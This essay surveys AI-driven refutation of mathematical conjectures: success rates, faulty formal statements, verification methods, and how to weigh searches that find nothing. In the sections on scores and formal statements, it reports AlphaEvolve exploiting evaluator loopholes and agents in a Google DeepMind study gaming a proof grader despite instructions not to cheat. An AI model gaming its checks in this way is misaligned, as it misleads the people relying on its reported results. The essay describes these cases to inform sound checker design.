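Sra had posed the question about matrix inverses in 2017. For positive numbers a and b, the sum 1/a + 1/b − 1/(a + b) is always positive. The same is true for longer lists if one adds the inverses of single numbers, subtracts those of sums of two, adds those of sums of three, and so on. Sra conjectured that this also holds for positive definite matrices, the matrix counterpart of positive numbers, and tested the case of four matrices numerically. That test could not have found a violation, because the statement is a theorem for up to five matrices. It fails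 for six, and a short program can check the counterexample, which consists of 3-by-3 matrices, in exact fractions.

One refuted statement had appeared as a theorem in a 2026 paper on Macdonald polynomials. In the smallest case, it requires 3/(1 + r + r²) ≥ 1/r for all r between 0 and 1. At r = 1/2, the left side is 12/7 and the right side is 2. The inequality fails for every such r because it would require (1 − r)² ≤ 0.

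The matrix Spencer case shows what a proof can add to a search. The conjecture bounds how small a sum of n matrices, each n by n, can be made by choosing a plus or minus sign for each. The bound includes an unspecified constant C. The counterexample is a family with n = 2ᵐ in which, even with the best choice of signs, the size of the sum exceeds the bound without C by a factor of (m − 1)/√(m + 1). This factor grows without limit, so no C works, but it doesn't exceed 10 until m = 103, when n is about 10³¹. A search over matrices that fit in a computer therefore couldn't have ruled out C = 10 with this family. The general proof takes less than a page.

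The theta function counterexample came from an attempt to prove the conjecture. GPT-5.5 had already proved two early cases. While Sra was working with the model on a proof for all cases, it found a violation in the ninth. Sra's software confirmed the violation with interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error.

### How often the models succeed

A collection of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, measured a success rate on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) that were already formalised in Lean. A model could use a command line, Lean and mathematical software, and succeeded if it submitted a valid Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation.

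With up to $50 to spend on each conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random subset of 100 conjectures, with $200 to spend on each. A tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that evolves a population of partial proofs much as AlphaEvolve evolves programs, had resolved 44 of the 492 at a similar cost per success. This is further evidence that evolutionary search is often unnecessary, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because AlphaProof Nexus used an older language model.

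A substantial minority of the successes were disproofs. They make up 7 of the 24 most expensive ones that Adamczewski lists. The share among the cheaper ones may well be different, since a small counterexample can be quick to find. One of the seven concerns the number of ways to write n as

π(k(k + 1)) + π(m(m + 1)/2),

where k and m are positive whole numbers and π(x) is the number of primes up to x. Zhi-Wei Sun had conjectured that 1, 4 and 6 are the only values of n with exactly one way. But 51,156 also has only one, with k = 16 and m = 1,119. The model established this by computing all the possibilities and proving in Lean that the computation was correct. So even a reasoning model may refute a conjecture by exhaustive search, with the difference that it writes the search program itself.

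These conjectures are mostly obscure. The set excludes famous problems, and the encyclopedia lists no links or references for nearly half of the sequences involved. The rate is lower on more prominent problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October 2026 release of results on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the rate is about 9%, including partial solutions. Each result took about three hours of computing on average.

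### Are models better at refuting than at proving?

In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all the most famous problems solved by language models had been solved with counterexamples. He added that the models could also prove difficult theorems, but that their best theorems were mostly less impressive than their best counterexamples. Standing lists of open problems showed the same pattern at the time. *How much has discovery accelerated?* counts three problems from such lists that AI had solved in 2026, all with counterexamples or constructions of examples.

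Gowers also shows that it isn't obvious what counts as a counterexample. Vinogradov's theorem states that every odd number beyond some N is a sum of three primes. Formally, this asserts that such an N exists, but nobody would say Vinogradov found an example of one. Gowers therefore reserves the word "counterexample" for an object that disproves something people had good reason to believe. By this standard, one of OpenAI's ten results, the first known group that is not "sofic", is only an example, because few experts were confident that every group is sofic.

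Gowers tentatively suggests that language models do well when the best method is to try many fairly standard ideas until one works, because they can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work fast. Some ways of looking for a counterexample, such as going through known examples, suit this style. Others need what Gowers calls a nose, a sense of whether the current approach is worth continuing. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* puts trying to prove the conjecture in the second group. But GPT-5.5 came across the theta function counterexample that way, so the boundary can't be sharp.

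Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release (21%) as counterexamples. They classify most of the results as general proofs, but that category can include disproofs of universal statements as well as proofs of them.

This is consistent with Gowers's observation, which covered only the handful of most famous results up to August, while the October figure covers a much larger set. A major exception to the pattern he saw came in November 2026, when Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. The October figure is the better guide to what models do across many problems, but without a comparable figure for people, it can't show whether models lean towards counterexamples more than human mathematicians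 do.

### Training models to disprove

Most training for mathematical reasoning rewards proofs, but Li and colleagues trained models to find counterexamples. They made practice problems by deleting a hypothesis from a proved theorem. Because a model gets no reward, and learns nothing, from a hard problem it never solves, they added a second reward that was easier to earn.

It uses the fact that any counterexample must violate the deleted hypothesis. In the earlier example about conditioning, the theorem required X and Z to be independent once Y is known. The model would earn the easier reward for proving in Lean that a candidate distribution breaks this independence, and the main reward for proving that conditioning increases the mutual information. The first proof is a step towards a counterexample but doesn't establish one. In each round of training, the model attempts the problems, Lean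 checks the answers, and the model trains on the successful ones, weighted by their rewards.

The trained model solved 47% to 74% more problems on its first attempt than the strongest model Li and colleagues compared it with. They tested it on three tasks: finding counterexamples, detecting faulty formalisations and detecting false steps in a chain of reasoning. Lean confirms only that some counterexample exists, so a model can propose a bad candidate, prove the statement with a different one, and still earn the reward for the bad one.

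## When is a reported counterexample wrong or beside the point?

Some reported counterexamples are invalid because the object doesn't meet the conjecture's hypotheses or doesn't violate its conclusion. Others are valid but refute only the conjecture as worded, not the claim its author intended. A better checker catches the invalid ones, but whether a valid one matters depends on what the conjecture was for.

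### Rounding error

Exact arithmetic settles whether a tiny violation is only rounding error, because the program stores every number as a fraction instead of rounding it. Fourteen of the 16 entries in Sra's *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* come with an exact certificate.

Logarithms and square roots usually aren't fractions, so quantities such as entropy often need interval arithmetic. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. If the limits on a violation are 0.0031 and 0.0032, the violation is real because both are positive. If they are −0.0001 and 0.0002, there may be no violation, and the program needs to calculate with more digits. Sra's other two entries, the theta function counterexample and a 21-by-21 matrix for which Sra has no closed-form disproof, rely on this method.

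Both methods still depend on the arithmetic software and the formula being correct. A mistyped formula gives a wrong answer however precise the arithmetic is, so it helps if someone else writes a second program from the text of the conjecture. People can also be too quick to suspect rounding. The counterexample that overturned a proof about natural latents in 2025 looked at first like rounding error.

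### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their experiments with AlphaEvolve, in which the system raised its score by exploiting loopholes in the evaluator. One loophole arose because the evaluator tested a condition only at separate points, when the condition applied to the whole function.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function cos(2000πx) passes because it equals 1 at every one of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between neighbours. If negative values improve the score, a search will tend to end up with functions like this one. Testing more points still leaves gaps, but interval arithmetic can bound a function over a whole interval at once. Between 0 and 0.001 it would give bounds of −1 and 1, and the function would fail the test.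 The evaluator could also allow only functions that can't be negative, such as squares.

Another loophole came from cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. If a model used as a judge wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 1,000, a search that submits 10,000 bad candidates will get about ten accepted and then build on them. Even a sound evaluator can steer a search badly. Georgiev and colleagues found that the optimiser sometimes moved toward trivial solutions, and they had to design the evaluator to prevent this.

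A strict checker at the end will stop a program from reporting a false counterexample, but the program can still spend a week exploiting a loophole without searching anywhere useful.

### A hypothesis silently broken

Numerical searches often treat a hypothesis as a penalty and accept candidates that come close to meeting it. That can produce a "counterexample" to a theorem. If X and Z are independent once Y is known, conditioning on Z never increases the mutual information between X and Y. Now let X and Y be independent fair bits, and let Z be their exclusive-or with probability 0.501 and the opposite bit with probability 0.499. Then

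I(X;Y) = 0 and I(X;Y|Z) ≈ 0.0000029.

The apparent violation is billions of times larger than rounding error, but the example doesn't satisfy the hypothesis, which requires I(X;Z|Y) to be exactly 0. Its value is also about 0.0000029. A program that checked the hypothesis with a tolerance of 0.00001 would treat that value as 0 and report that it had refuted the theorem. Exact arithmetic helps only if the checker uses it for the hypotheses as well as the conclusion.

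A model that reasons in prose can make the same mistake without any numbers. A footnote in Sra's collection, dated August 2026, reports an allegation that this happened in the disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, one of the ten results from OpenAI's Astra. The conjecture concerns groups in which every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The disproof allegedly uses a group with infinitely many elements that commute with everything, and each of those has only one conjugate, itself. If so, the group doesn't meet the hypotheses and the conjecture is still open. The footnote gives no further details.

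A proof assistant prevents this mistake for every hypothesis in the formal statement. Lean accepts a refutation only after the prover has shown that the object meets each one. Readers still have to trust the formal statement itself, which may omit a condition that the original author took for granted.

### Formal statements that say something else

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives as an example the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded. One plausible Lean version leaves out the condition that the set is non-empty. The empty set is compact, and no function attains a maximum on it, so a prover could refute the formal statement in a line even though the intended theorem is true.

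Another version changes the order of the quantifiers. In the theorem, some point x has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. In the altered version, every y has some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y. According to the paper, current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept both altered versions along with the correct one.

Formal statements written by specialists are sometimes wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, started at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open conjectures. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not have the intended meaning. Some were mistranslated, and others followed an informal text that omitted a convention or was itself wrong. When several people tried to formalise Erdős problem 978, which is about powers that divide the values of a polynomial, they found that the published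 question lacked several hypotheses.

An audit of 100 statements from the collection, all outside the open category, found 14 unfaithful to the originals. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four could not be proved as stated, and three were too weak. The maintainers also run automated provers on the collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs, and report that inspecting the results mainly reveals faulty statements. So if a machine quickly refutes a formalised conjecture, the first thing to suspect is an error in the formal statement.

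The best remedy is for a second person to formalise the informal text without looking at the first version, and for someone then to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. It also helps to prove easy facts about each new definition, since a wrong definition often makes an easy fact false. The collection contains 2,144 such tests. Formalising a conjecture before a counterexample appears is another safeguard. The statement of the Jacobian conjecture was already in the collection when its counterexample appeared, so nobody could have adapted the statement to fit.

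Two people can still misread a sentence in the same way, and two copies of one language model probably will. Software verification has the same problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the team behind the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, needed many rounds to make the formal specification match the intended behaviour. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions to a model that describe a wrong, vacuous or trivially true statement as the most common failure in translating informal claims into formal ones. The instructions tell the model to leave a faithful statement unproved rather than prove a weaker one.

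A file can also compile without proving the intended statement. *Formal Conjectures* therefore accepts a proof only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. This rules out "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile. The maintainers also run two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check that a submission proves the right statement, and they inspect new solutions by hand. These precautions are necessary. In a 2026 Google DeepMind study that Clark describes in *Import AI 472*, some of the 100 agents gamed the automatic proof grader, although they had been told not to cheat.

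Even the strictest checker relies on Lean's kernel, which has had bugs, and on the formal statement matching the intended claim. An independent check reduces the risk from kernel bugs, and the 2026 Lean proof about natural latents had such a check.

### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

Most of the refutations described so far became known because they succeeded. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, October 2026) instead randomly sampled 200 recent mathematics preprints that pose an open conjecture, and took one conjecture from each. OpenAI's models attempted the conjectures in up to three passes. Each later pass covered only the conjectures that were still unresolved, and the model received the earlier attempts.

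| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | | | 70 | 55 |

The median cost of an attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the pass. A new instance of the same model reviewed each of the 125 proposed solutions, and these reviews upheld 84% of them. No expert checked them. The reviewing instance may repeat the solver's mistakes, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a rate of solved problems.

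The models also rated how original the upheld counterexamples were. In each of the first two passes, about 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning objects on a specialist's standard list of things to try, and the rest came from standard constructions. In the third pass, five out of six involved a choice that a specialist wouldn't find by routine search.

Some of the objects, such as a loop of five points, a graph with a single point and the group with only one element, were so simple that the conjectures were probably meant to exclude them. Several answers stated that the counterexample refutes the conjecture exactly as written, then listed changes to the wording that would rule it out. The reviewing model judged that a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes plausibly depended on imprecise wording, even though the prompts had instructed the models to read each conjecture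 as intended.

Conjectures in papers are rarely self-contained. An assumption may appear only in the introduction, or be left unstated because everyone in the subfield makes it. Jenne and colleagues had a model extract the necessary context for the later passes, but the extracts often proved insufficient in review, even after the team improved the prompt and tried stronger models.

This affects whether we should conclude that language models are better at refuting than at proving. Counterexamples lead proofs by 70 to 55, but the lead disappears if 15 of the counterexamples exploit careless wording. In the third pass, after the easy cases were gone, proofs outnumbered counterexamples. Part of the models' apparent skill at refutation may therefore be skill at finding badly worded conjectures. The count of proofs is also inflated, since later preprints had already settled nine of the conjectures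 that the models proved.

### Rules for admitting a counterexample

Sra's three admission criteria (prior publication, exact wording and independent verification) make it harder to claim an easy refutation. Requiring prior publication excludes statements invented to be refuted. Requiring exact wording excludes counterexamples to a stronger or altered version of the conjecture, unless that version also appeared in public first.

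Whether a counterexample applies can depend on the exact wording of the conjecture. Borcea and Brändén asked four related questions about stable polynomials. The polynomial that GPT-5 Pro found in January 2026 shows that the answer to two of them is no, but it satisfies the inequalities in the other two. Those stayed open until GPT-5.6 Pro found further polynomials in July.

None of the criteria requires the refuted statement to be the one its author meant, so a graph with a single point could meet all three. Sra concedes that an altered statement may be more natural, but still excludes it to keep the rule strict. That seems reasonable for a public collection, because otherwise the person claiming a refutation would decide what the conjecture really was. Whoever proposed the conjecture still has to decide what to do next.

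### Lakatos on what to do with a counterexample

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, studied this decision through the history of one formula. Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

In Lakatos's imaginary classroom, a teacher presents Cauchy's proof that V − E + F = 2 for polyhedra. The teacher cuts out one face, which lowers V − E + F by one, and stretches the rest flat. The teacher then draws diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Finally, the teacher removes the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the original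 polyhedron had 2.

A pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes only a face. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, because it refutes a step of the proof but not the conjecture. The formula V − E + F = 2 is still true of the cube. A global counterexample refutes the conjecture. Examples are a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which V − E + F = 4, and a picture frame, for which the total is 0.

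One pupil wants to give up the conjecture at once. Another replies that the hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron and offers a new definition that excludes it. Each further counterexample leads to another new definition, a practice Lakatos calls monster-barring. A third pupil mocks it by proposing to define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the conjecture true but worthless.

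Lakatos prefers to go back to the proof and look for the step that fails. The hollow cube and the picture frame both fail at the first step, because neither can be stretched flat after losing one face. Making that step a hypothesis gives a true theorem about polyhedra that can be stretched flat. In the later steps of the method, quoted in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), mathematicians look for the new concept in other proofs, recheck whatever they had derived from the refuted conjecture, and turn the counterexamples into examples of something new. That is roughly what happened here. For a surface in one piece, V − E + F falls by 2 with each tunnel through the solid, and the formula became one of the starting points of topology.

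These cases suggest when each response is right. The statement should change if the counterexample breaks a particular step of the proof, because that step shows which hypothesis is missing. A definition should change if people who had never heard of the conjecture would also reject the counterexample. A group theorist who wrote "group" but meant "group with more than one element" can just correct the wording. The whole idea is doubtful if counterexamples remain under every definition that anyone finds reasonable.

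### When a theorem stands in for an idea

In agent foundations, the definitions are usually as uncertain as the theorems, so a single counterexample rarely settles whether to change the definition or the conjecture. Researchers have allowed for this when setting prizes. In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error. If the stochastic latent had error ε, a bound of 2ε or 3ε for the deterministic one would have been enough.

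A counterexample could earn only part of the money, depending on how much hope it left for similar conjectures. For instance, a distribution whose best deterministic latent has an error of 4ε refutes the 3ε version but leaves a 10ε version open. A family of distributions in which the ratio of error to ε grows without limit refutes the version for every constant factor.

Wentworth sets a similar standard for another problem, showing that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of states very likely contains a world model and a search process. A proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks. Wentworth doesn't accept the quick disproof obtained by treating the environment as an arbitrary program and citing general limits on what can be proved about programs, because real environments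 are not arbitrary programs.

Readers suggested physical counterexamples, including a nuclear bomb and a virus that makes a whole population cough. Others replied that a bomb does the same thing whatever its surroundings, and that a virus that never changes fails once immune systems adapt. This resembles monster-barring, since each reply adds a condition to exclude an example. But the condition has an independent justification here, because Wentworth had meant to require robust steering and left out the word "robust".

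A 2024 counterexample had more serious consequences. Earlier theorems covered two agents with the same probability distribution over some observed variables. If each agent summarises the variables with a natural latent, the two latents contain approximately the same information, so one agent's concepts can be translated into the other's. Two real agents will hardly ever have identical distributions, so the theory needs a version for distributions that are close. Wentworth's post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that the obvious version, which measures closeness by KL divergence, is false.

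Let X be a million random bits sent into a communication channel, and Y the million bits that come out. If the channel works, Y equals X. Then X is a natural latent, because it accounts for all the dependence between input and output and can be recovered from either. If the channel is broken, Y is random and independent of X, so there is no dependence to account for and the natural latent is empty. One agent assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and the other assigns the same probability to it working.

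The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, because whatever one agent expects to see is about 2⁵⁰ times less likely according to the other. Each latent is still natural for its own agent, with an error of about 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit, even though one latent contains a million bits and the other contains none.

The same construction works with n bits and a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. The divergence is then about k, the error is about n · 2⁻ᵏ, and the difference between the latents is n. If n = 2^(k/2), the error shrinks towards zero as k grows, while the difference grows exponentially with the divergence. This family of counterexamples rules out every bound proportional to the divergence or to a power of it, whatever the constant.

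The post considers three repairs. One is to stop measuring closeness with KL divergence, because a working channel and a broken one are intuitively very different. Wentworth is reluctant to do this because KL divergence fits well with information theory and thermodynamics, which the theory is meant to connect to. Another is to change the theorem so that both agents look for latents of one true distribution.

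The third repair is to strengthen the requirements for a natural latent. One can always construct a latent by resampling each variable, which means drawing a new value from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the two agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about X and Y. A July 2024 addition to the post proves a bound of this kind for any two distributions. Wentworth calls the bound mediocre because it gets worse in proportion to the number of variables.

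Several commenters doubted that anything needed repair. One compared the agents to scientists with rival theories of the brain, whose concepts can be overturned by a short paper reporting a decisive experiment. Fifty bits of evidence should sometimes change how an agent divides up the world, so perhaps the theorem required the wrong thing. The same commenter questioned whether two systems trained on slightly different data would ever differ in the way these agents do, and suggested measuring how close two distributions are by comparing the actions an agent should take under each.

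The counterexample is valid, and anyone can check it by hand. It refutes one precise version of the idea that agents in similar circumstances form similar concepts, but the idea survives in other forms. A later theorem uses a stronger requirement, although it was prompted by the separate question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows that if a latent over a mixture of distributions stays natural when the mixture's weights change, it is also natural over each distribution in the mixture.

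## What does a search that finds nothing show?

Most counterexample searches end without a counterexample. When one does, either the conjecture is true, or it is false and the search missed every counterexample. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation.

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the conjecture is true. Let d be the probability that the search would find a counterexample if one exists. If the conjecture is true, a search with a sound checker is certain to find nothing. If it is false, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − d. After an empty search, the probability that the conjecture is true is therefore

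p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

If a conjecture has a prior probability p = 0.5 of being true, and a search has a probability d = 0.8 of finding a counterexample if one exists, then a search that finds nothing raises the probability that the conjecture is true to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. With d = 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. An exhaustive SAT search has d = 1 for the sizes it covers, so finding nothing makes the conjecture certain for those sizes.

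If a search has probability d of finding a counterexample when the conjecture is false, an empty search multiplies the odds that the conjecture is true by 1/(1 − d), which is 5 for d = 0.8. Two such searches would multiply the odds by 25 and raise the probability p that the conjecture is true from 0.5 to 0.96, but only if d is still 0.8 for the second search after the first has failed. It is usually lower. Suppose a false conjecture is equally likely to have a small counterexample, which the search always finds, or only huge ones, which it never finds. The first empty search then raises p from 0.5 to 0.67, and repeating it adds nothing. Similarly, one more search of the usual kind adds little support for an old conjecture, because earlier searches would already have found the easy counterexamples.

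### Misjudging d

People who look for lost ships and aircraft use the same rule. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe a case in which the estimate of d was badly wrong, in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and two ships spent a month listening for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders. Stone's team later estimated that the sensors had a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and that each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. That gave d = 0.72 if the beacons would survive or fail together, and 0.92 if they would do so independently. The team settled on 0.77.

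The wreck was inside the area the ships had covered. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal, so the crash had probably disabled both beacons and the true d was close to 0. The team had suspected this and drawn a second map assuming the beacons were dead. On that map, the wreck's location had a high probability.

An estimate of d should therefore account for the chance that the search could not have worked. If that chance is 0.2, d is at most 0.8, and an empty search can't raise p from 0.5 to more than 0.83, however long it runs. In mathematics, a search can fail this way because the score has a bug, the search space contains no counterexample, or the violations are too small for the program to measure.

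### Conjectures that passed their checks

In 1919 George Pólya compared whole numbers that have an even number of prime factors, such as 10 = 2 · 5, with those that have an odd number, such as 12 = 2 · 2 · 3. Let L(x) be the number of the first kind up to x minus the number of the second kind. Pólya conjectured that L(x) is never positive from x = 2 onwards. The evidence included a calculation up to 1,500, according to *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (2011). Lehman (1960), in *On Liouville's Function*, reports that a 1955 check up to 802,000 and a later one up to a million found no counterexample.

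*A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function* (Tanaka, 1980) established that the first failure is at 906,150,257. The check up to a million had covered about 0.1% of that range. Random sampling would also have done badly, because all the failures between 2 and a billion lie in one window about 338,000 numbers wide. The million checks were far from independent tests, since L(x) changes by only 1 at each step.

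Theory was more useful than checking case by case. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that the conjecture would imply an exact relation between the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. This cast doubt on the conjecture, and Brent and van de Lune (2011) write in *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function* that its disproof in 1958 was no surprise. Brian Haselgrove's disproof showed that L(x) is positive infinitely often but gave no example. To find one, Lehman used the zeros to approximate L(x), saw a peak near 905 million, and calculated L(x) exactly at a few points around it. Each calculation took about 16 minutes, and the seventh gave a positive value. Calculating L(x) directly for every x up to a billion would have taken at least 1,000 hours. In Bayesian terms, the theory lowered p, and it raised d by showing where to look.

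The bunkbed conjecture, from 1985, is about random networks. The network starts as a graph with an identical copy above it, like the two levels of a bunk bed. Vertical posts join some of the points to their copies. Each line in the two levels is then deleted at random with the same probability, while all the posts stay. The conjecture is that a point u on the lower level is at least as likely to remain connected to another lower point v as to v's copy on the upper level. This seems obvious, because a path to the upper level has to use a post.

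*The bunkbed conjecture is false* (Gladkov, Pak and Zimin, 2025) disproves the conjecture with a graph that has 7,222 points, 14,442 lines and three posts. The two probabilities differ by less than 10⁻⁴³³¹. A version with 82 points also works, with a difference of about 10⁻⁴⁷.

Before finding the disproof, the team used a computer to test every connected graph with up to eight points and found no violation. They then adapted Wagner's neural-network method to graphs with 20 and 30 points and three to five posts. To score a graph, the program estimated both probabilities from 4,000 random deletions. In all six runs on a computing cluster, with different settings, the two probabilities approached 1/2 and came within 0.01 of each other, and the conjectured inequality held at every stage. The team stopped because the results were so similar.

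The search could not have succeeded. An estimate from 4,000 samples has a typical error of about 0.008, and detecting a difference of 10⁻⁴⁷ would take around 10⁹⁴ samples. The smallest counterexample the team knows of for equal deletion probabilities is also much larger than any graph they searched. If the probabilities can differ between lines, 28 points are enough for a counterexample, but the violation is then about 10⁻⁷⁸. The agreement between the six runs provided almost no evidence because they all had the same limits on size and precision.

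Even if a graph with 100 lines had appeared to violate the conjecture, the team couldn't have confirmed it by checking all 2¹⁰⁰ ways to delete lines. Changing the search space worked. Lawrence Hollom had refuted a related conjecture about hypergraphs, in which a single link can join three points. His counterexample has ten points and six links, and the probabilities are 12/64 and 13/64, so a person can check it by hand. Gladkov and colleagues replaced each link with an ordinary graph of 1,205 points that behaves enough like it. The difference of 1/64 remains only in extremely rare cases, so the final violation is very small.

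The checks on the Jacobian conjecture were sound but covered the wrong cases. In 1983 Tzuong-Tsieng Moh ruled out all two-dimensional counterexamples of degree up to 100, though he gave a detailed proof only for the smallest case. In *Increasing the degree of a possible counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2022), Guccione, Guccione and colleagues confirmed his result and raised the limit to 108. Below degree 125 they left only one case open, a pair of polynomials with degrees 72 and 108. These results were much stronger than tests of individual examples, because each excluded case covers infinitely many maps.

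*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* notes that the three-dimensional counterexample of July 2026 consists of polynomials of degrees 7, 6 and 5. The earlier results covered only two dimensions, so the counterexample doesn't contradict them. Any two-dimensional counterexample would extend to three dimensions, but a three-dimensional one need not yield a counterexample in two. The conjecture was therefore less likely to fail in two dimensions than in three, and the lack of a known counterexample in two dimensions was only weak evidence that none existed in three.

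These three conjectures are a biased sample, because people remember them for having failed. Many conjectures that have survived long searches for counterexamples are true. In 2025, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* listed a long search that found no counterexample among its evidence for the natural latents conjecture. According to a note later added to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a valid proof followed, although the ratio between the two kinds of error can be larger than the searches had indicated.

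### No size limit works for every claim

For some kinds of conjecture, one can prove that there is no general rule for when to stop searching. Many claims in information theory have the form "if these variables are conditionally independent in these ways, they are also conditionally independent in that way". For example, if X is independent of Y, and also independent of Z once Y is known, then X is independent of Y and Z together. Other claims of this form are false, such as the claim that if X and Y are independent, they are still independent once Z is known, which the exclusive-or bits refute.

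A counterexample is a distribution that has all the listed independences but lacks the last one. If each variable takes at most m values, an algorithm can decide whether a counterexample exists, because the conditions become polynomial equations and inequalities in finitely many probabilities. A program could run this algorithm for m = 2, then m = 3, and so on, and it would eventually refute the claim if it is false but run forever if it is true.

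To stop the program safely, one would need a size limit, which is a rule for calculating from the claim a number m such that, if the claim is false, it has a counterexample with at most m values per variable. No computable limit exists, because one could then decide any claim of this form by calculating m, searching that far and stopping. Li (2022) proved in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication* that no algorithm can decide all such claims. Kühne and Yashfe (2022) independently proved the same result in *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids*.

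For any computable limit on the size of counterexamples searched, however fast it grows with the length of the claim, some false claims have only larger counterexamples. Li states a similar conclusion for communication networks whose nodes may combine messages before passing them on. For any computable function of a network's size, some solvable network needs an alphabet larger than the function's value.

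The proof turns independence statements into algebra. If three variables are pairwise independent and any two determine the third, then all three take the same number of values, and each variable's values are equally likely. The exclusive-or bits are the smallest example. Li combines such triples among seven variables so that their values must behave like the elements of a finite group under addition. With more variables, independence statements can express equations in finite algebraic systems, and no algorithm can decide in general which equations follow from which.

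Two further results concern forms of conjecture common in work on natural latents. The first is about Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. A fast algorithm finds every independence that follows from one diagram. Li (2024) proved in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* that no algorithm can do this for two diagrams together. It is even possible to construct two diagrams and an independence that follows from them, although the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can't prove that it does. Every search for a counterexample to that independence would fail.

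The second result concerns approximation, which matters because natural latents usually meet their conditions only approximately. Yashfe (2025) proved in *On the recognition problem for limits of entropy functions* that no algorithm can decide whether distributions come arbitrarily close to a given list of entropies. The approximate version of the implication problem is therefore undecidable too.

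These theorems are about all claims of a given form, with any number of variables. A particular conjecture about three or four variables may still have a proof, or a limit on how large its smallest counterexample could be. Without either, a search over variables with up to ten values supports the conjecture only to the extent that there is reason to expect that, if the conjecture is false, it has a small counterexample.

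### How to estimate d

The most direct method is to run the same search on similar conjectures that are known to be false and count how often it finds a counterexample. One way to produce such conjectures is to delete a hypothesis from a proved theorem, as *Learning to Disprove* does. In the search for the Air France wreck, the sonar detected oil drums on the sea floor, which similarly showed that the equipment was working.

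Success on ten out of ten planted conjectures does not establish that d is close to 1. A search with d = 0.74 would get the same result one time in twenty, and with that value an empty search raises p from 0.5 to only 0.79. Known counterexamples also tend to be easy to find, so the success rate on them probably overestimates d for an open conjecture. Planting smaller and smaller violations until the search starts to miss them helps show what size it can detect. A planted difference of 0.001 would have shown the bunkbed team that 4,000 samples were too few.

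Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve missed some known results, so its failure to refute Sidorenko's conjecture is weaker evidence that the conjecture is true than it would otherwise be.

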